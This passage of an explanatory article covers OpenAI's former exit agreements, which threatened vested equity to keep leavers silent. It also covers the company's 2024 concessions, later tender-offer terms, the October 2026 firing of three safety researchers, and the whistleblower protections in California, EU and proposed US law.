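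The terms probably silenced leavers without keeping anyone at the company, but the number of departures is poor evidence for this. Goldman named eight people, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had left after Sutskever and Leike did in mid-May. Most or all of them probably left after OpenAI had promised to stop threatening vested units, so they did not face that threat when they left. The old terms might even have been holding people back until OpenAI dropped them. However, OpenAI broke up the superalignment team at about the same time, which gave its members another reason to leave.

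Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had paid much attention to the line about a release in their joining papers, and most saw the full contract only after resigning, so its terms could not have affected their decision to resign. The exceptions were those who had heard rumours, or who already planned to criticise the company and checked what it would cost them.

Unvested units and future grants were a more obvious reason to stay, and would have had the same effect under an ordinary contract. Stock compensation became very large, averaging $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Quartz. Platformer considered the value of staff equity part of the background to November 2023, when the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. But Aschenbrenner, who did not sign the employees' letter, recalled pressure from others to sign, so the number of signatures is an unreliable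 measure of how much equity influenced staff.

The terms' effect on when Kokotajlo left is harder to detect. He told Goldman that he had considered leaving before the crisis of November 2023 and that "in retrospect, I should have just done it", but he did not say that equity had delayed him. He left soon after the third tender closed, but he still held $1.7 million in units and was willing to lose them, which suggests that he did not time his departure for financial gain.

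In a later case, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over AI risk, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he still owned equity in OpenAI. That may have made it easier for him to give up the Anthropic equity.

Someone who waits for a vesting date before resigning looks like anyone else who resigns, and people who stay for the money do not usually say so. Such people may not even think of money as their reason. Kokotajlo told Goldman that majority opinion and staff incentives shaped which views counted as reasonable inside an AI company. He was not surprised that these companies concluded that winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity, since "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

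## How did OpenAI respond, and what terms do leavers face now?

Someone who leaves OpenAI in late 2026 keeps their vested shares without having to promise silence, but until the company goes public, they can generally sell only when it arranges a sale. OpenAI dropped the threat to vested units within a week of Piper's first article in May 2024. It loosened its control over sales more slowly, and only partly.

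### The concessions of May 2024

On 17 May, after the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." In the statement, OpenAI did not admit that it had ever threatened people who refused to sign, and it offered nothing to those who had signed.

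Altman admitted more in a post on X the next day, Business Insider reported. He confirmed that the contract was real and wrote that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", which should never have been in any document. He added that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Former employees who were worried about an agreement they had signed could contact him to have it fixed, which meant that people under a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI had to ask its chief executive to lift it.

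Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision had been in place since 2019. By his account, people had been leaving under this threat for as long as OpenAI had been granting units. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, and he took the blame for the delay. Kwon's "month" was approximate, but Piper published similar terms from exit papers dated as late as 29 April, so OpenAI seems to have kept using the terms for at least a short while after its staff noticed the problem.

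On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That day OpenAI also issued a fuller statement, the first to change anything for people who had already signed. The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

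In its message to former staff on 23 May, OpenAI said that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). CNBC, which also saw the message, reported that OpenAI would not enforce the clauses against recruiting its staff either.

Bloomberg described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. The exception for mutual agreements is understandable, since OpenAI had also promised not to disparage those employees. But the people with enough bargaining power to get such a promise were probably senior, and their criticism would have carried the most weight. OpenAI could have released them while keeping its own promise. It has not said how many people the exception covers.

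Some critics doubted that the message bound OpenAI, because nobody had signed a new contract or given anything in return. That worry is probably overstated for the release from non-disparagement. Section 1541 of California's Civil Code allows one party to release another from an obligation in writing "with or without new consideration", so a clear written release would have been enough if California law governed the contract. The promise never to cancel units is less secure because it concerns OpenAI's future conduct. Even so, a former employee who spoke out in reliance on that promise would have had a respectable argument that it bound the company.

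### What Altman knew

Altman's denial looked weaker after Vox published the April 2023 Aestas agreement, which contained the cancellation clause. All three signatures on its signature page were his. Other executives had signed the exit papers, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the letter that restated the 60-day rule, and Lightcap had signed the General Release.

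Altman's signature shows that he approved the agreement and had every opportunity to read it, but not that he read section 7.5, since chief executives routinely sign long documents prepared by lawyers. The agreement was also narrower than the contract leavers received. Someone who had read every published page would have known that OpenAI could cancel a leaver's units, but not that it was using this power to keep leavers silent.

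Altman's post was mainly about cancellation, so the agreement bears directly on his denial. If he had read the document, the denial was false, and if he hadn't, he had signed three times for a power over his employees' savings without finding out what it was.

The exit papers are harder to explain as an oversight. The letter given to departing employees was short and stated the threat plainly. Staff may have applied Kwon's signature electronically without showing him each copy, but if he read even one, he knew about the condition. He did not address this when he apologized for the delay. No exit paper signed by Altman has become public.

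Some critics argued instead that Altman could not have believed that nearly everyone who left had promised never to criticise OpenAI without getting anything in return for the promise. This argument is persuasive only if he knew they were making the promise.

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have ended up in the agreement without Altman's knowledge, and whether his signature contradicted his public statements. The company did not directly answer the first question and did not respond to the second. Kwon said that OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

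The most serious accusation came from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, who said in a sworn declaration in April 2025 that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the non-disparagement agreements and his involvement in them, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The declaration accompanied a brief that Lessig filed for twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, but said in a statement about the restructuring that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere".

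Markov's accusation is broader than what the signatures show, because it covers the gag as well as the cancellation clause. He made it under oath and against his own financial interest. He told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, which would lose value if Musk won. But he was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and as a former researcher he could testify more easily to what Altman told staff than to what Altman privately knew. The lawsuit did not settle the matter, because a judge dismissed it after the jury found that Musk had filed too late (Fortune, 2026).

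### Equal access to tender offers

OpenAI's May promises about cancelling units and about former employees' criticism of the company did not cover exclusion from tender offers, which it had threatened when a leaver challenged the contract. In June 2024, the company told staff that current and former employees would be able to take part equally in its annual tender offers.

The first sale under the new policy, in December 2024, slightly favored current employees. SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity at $210 a share, Goldman reported, and about 400 current and former employees qualified. Each could sell up to $10 million, but if they offered more than SoftBank wanted to buy, current employees had priority. OpenAI assured former employees only that they could sell up to $2 million each, which had been their maximum in at least two earlier rounds.

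Former staff with more than $2 million in eligible equity had no guarantee of selling it all. OpenAI put the eligible equity at $2 billion, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If everyone had tried to sell, former staff would have absorbed the whole shortfall. However, OpenAI seems to have dropped its penalty for joining a competitor. Goldman noted that three Anthropic executives who had left OpenAI in 2021, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared to qualify for the sale.

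The next two sales were much larger. Clark (2025) described plans for the first in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. Negi reports in *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained* that more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in that sale, and that roughly 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. Those 75 people would account for about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* relayed a Bloomberg report on the 2026 sale.

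| Sale | Amount | Valuation of OpenAI | Buyers | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | Current and former staff with grants more than two years old, up to $10 million each |
| October 2025 | About $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank | Current and former staff, up to $30 million each, after a reported two-year wait |
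| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | Current and former staff; detailed limits not public |

Former employees were eligible for all three sales, and no report has emerged of OpenAI excluding anyone for criticising it. That record is better evidence than the promises, because critics had received no such assurance before the old rounds. But OpenAI still decides whether to hold a sale and who qualifies. In 2026 it was also the buyer, so it had a reason to prefer a low price, and it knew more about the business than most of the sellers did.

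### Shares in place of units

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profits. The restructuring removed the cap on what units could earn and converted them into ordinary stock, so holders now owned part of the company.

The conversion made a stock market listing more practical, but it did not let staff sell whenever they liked. Private companies usually restrict transfers of their shares, and some keep a right to buy them back. OpenAI's current stock agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether they include a power like the old one to buy out former employees. OpenAI's statement that it "never will take away vested equity" suggests that the agreements do not let it cancel shares without payment, but a forced purchase at fair value would not obviously break that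 promise.

New employees also begin to own their equity sooner, because in December 2025 OpenAI ended the waiting period before any of it vests (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Walker saw the change as a way to compete for scarce engineers, but it also helps people who fall out with the company early. Under the new rule, Aschenbrenner would already have owned much of the equity that OpenAI offered him for signing the exit papers.

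OpenAI has also made it easier to donate equity to charity. It dropped its earlier plan to favour active employees and told staff by email that current and former employees with eligible shares could take part, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*. Former employees can now give up a financial interest in OpenAI without profiting from it, although the company still decides which shares are eligible.

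A listing prospectus would normally set out some of these terms, but OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and has not made it public. Altman has since told staff to expect a listing "within the next year" and said the company had filed to keep an earlier date possible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He added that progress on self-improving AI might be a reason to stay private longer.

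### A former researcher who could speak but not sell

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months as a researcher, to start a company selling training data to AI developers. Within a day he posted that the leading AI companies were overvalued and that former colleagues should sell their shares if they could. He wrote that OpenAI's value might fall by half after a listing but was unlikely to double. Ho told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he himself had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until OpenAI had listed and a lock-up, a period when insiders may not sell, had ended.

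Someone who left after eight months would have kept no equity under the vesting schedule in the 2023 agreement. Ho's posts might also have put his equity at risk under the old General Release, since OpenAI could have argued that they were disparaging and meant to harm its reputation. By 2026 he had vested shares and could say publicly that they were overpriced.

Ho did not explain which rule kept him out of tender offers, but the two-year wait reported for earlier sales would explain it. If that rule still applies and depends on the age of the grant, he might qualify in late 2027, provided OpenAI is still private and holds a sale. If it goes public before then, he will have to wait for the lock-up to end, which takes about six months at many companies. If the value halves in the meantime, as he fears, he would have about $350,000.

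A waiting rule like this doesn't punish anyone for speaking, and it applies equally to the company's critics and admirers, but it can still affect what people do. Employees who want to sell before leaving have a reason to stay until their shares qualify, and those who have already left have a reason not to damage the share price. Ho said the shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to them. He and Markov both spoke out even though it could have cost them money. Others may have kept quiet for that reason, but they would be hard to identify.

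### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

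The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule on sensitive information while raising a genuine safety concern. An outsider cannot say whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the three shared and what permission they had.

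Neither side has said publicly what happened to the researchers' equity. OpenAI's promises since 2024, and its withdrawal of the old term on dismissal for cause, imply that the researchers kept whatever had vested. Unvested equity normally lapses on dismissal, whatever the reason. For a researcher with a large recent grant, that loss could be much larger than what OpenAI threatened to take from Kokotajlo, and it would happen without an exit contract.

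### Whistleblower laws since 2024

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

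The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR are not covered, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not have qualified by themselves, although any warnings the three researchers gave their managers might have.

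SB 53 does not mention equity. Its ban on restrictive contracts would cover a clause that cancelled an employee's shares for reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general. Its ban on retaliation could also cover excluding an employee from a tender offer for making such a report. But the act protects "employees", so it may not cover people who have already left, and it does not protect general criticism in public. If OpenAI had kept the General Release, SB 53 would have done little to help a leaver like Kokotajlo.

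European law gives whistleblowers broader protection in some respects. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act, with protection due to apply from August 2026. The directive covers former workers and treats financial loss as a possible form of retaliation, so cancelling a leaver's shares could count as retaliation. It also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report. The directive would help staff at OpenAI's European offices more than the larger number who work in San Francisco.

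US Senator Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would protect current and former employees, and would stop companies from using employment agreements to waive its protections. It provides for reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. A former employee who lost access to a share sale could try to claim that compensation, but would have to show how much money they lost by missing the sale. That is difficult when the employer decides whether there will be another sale and at what price.
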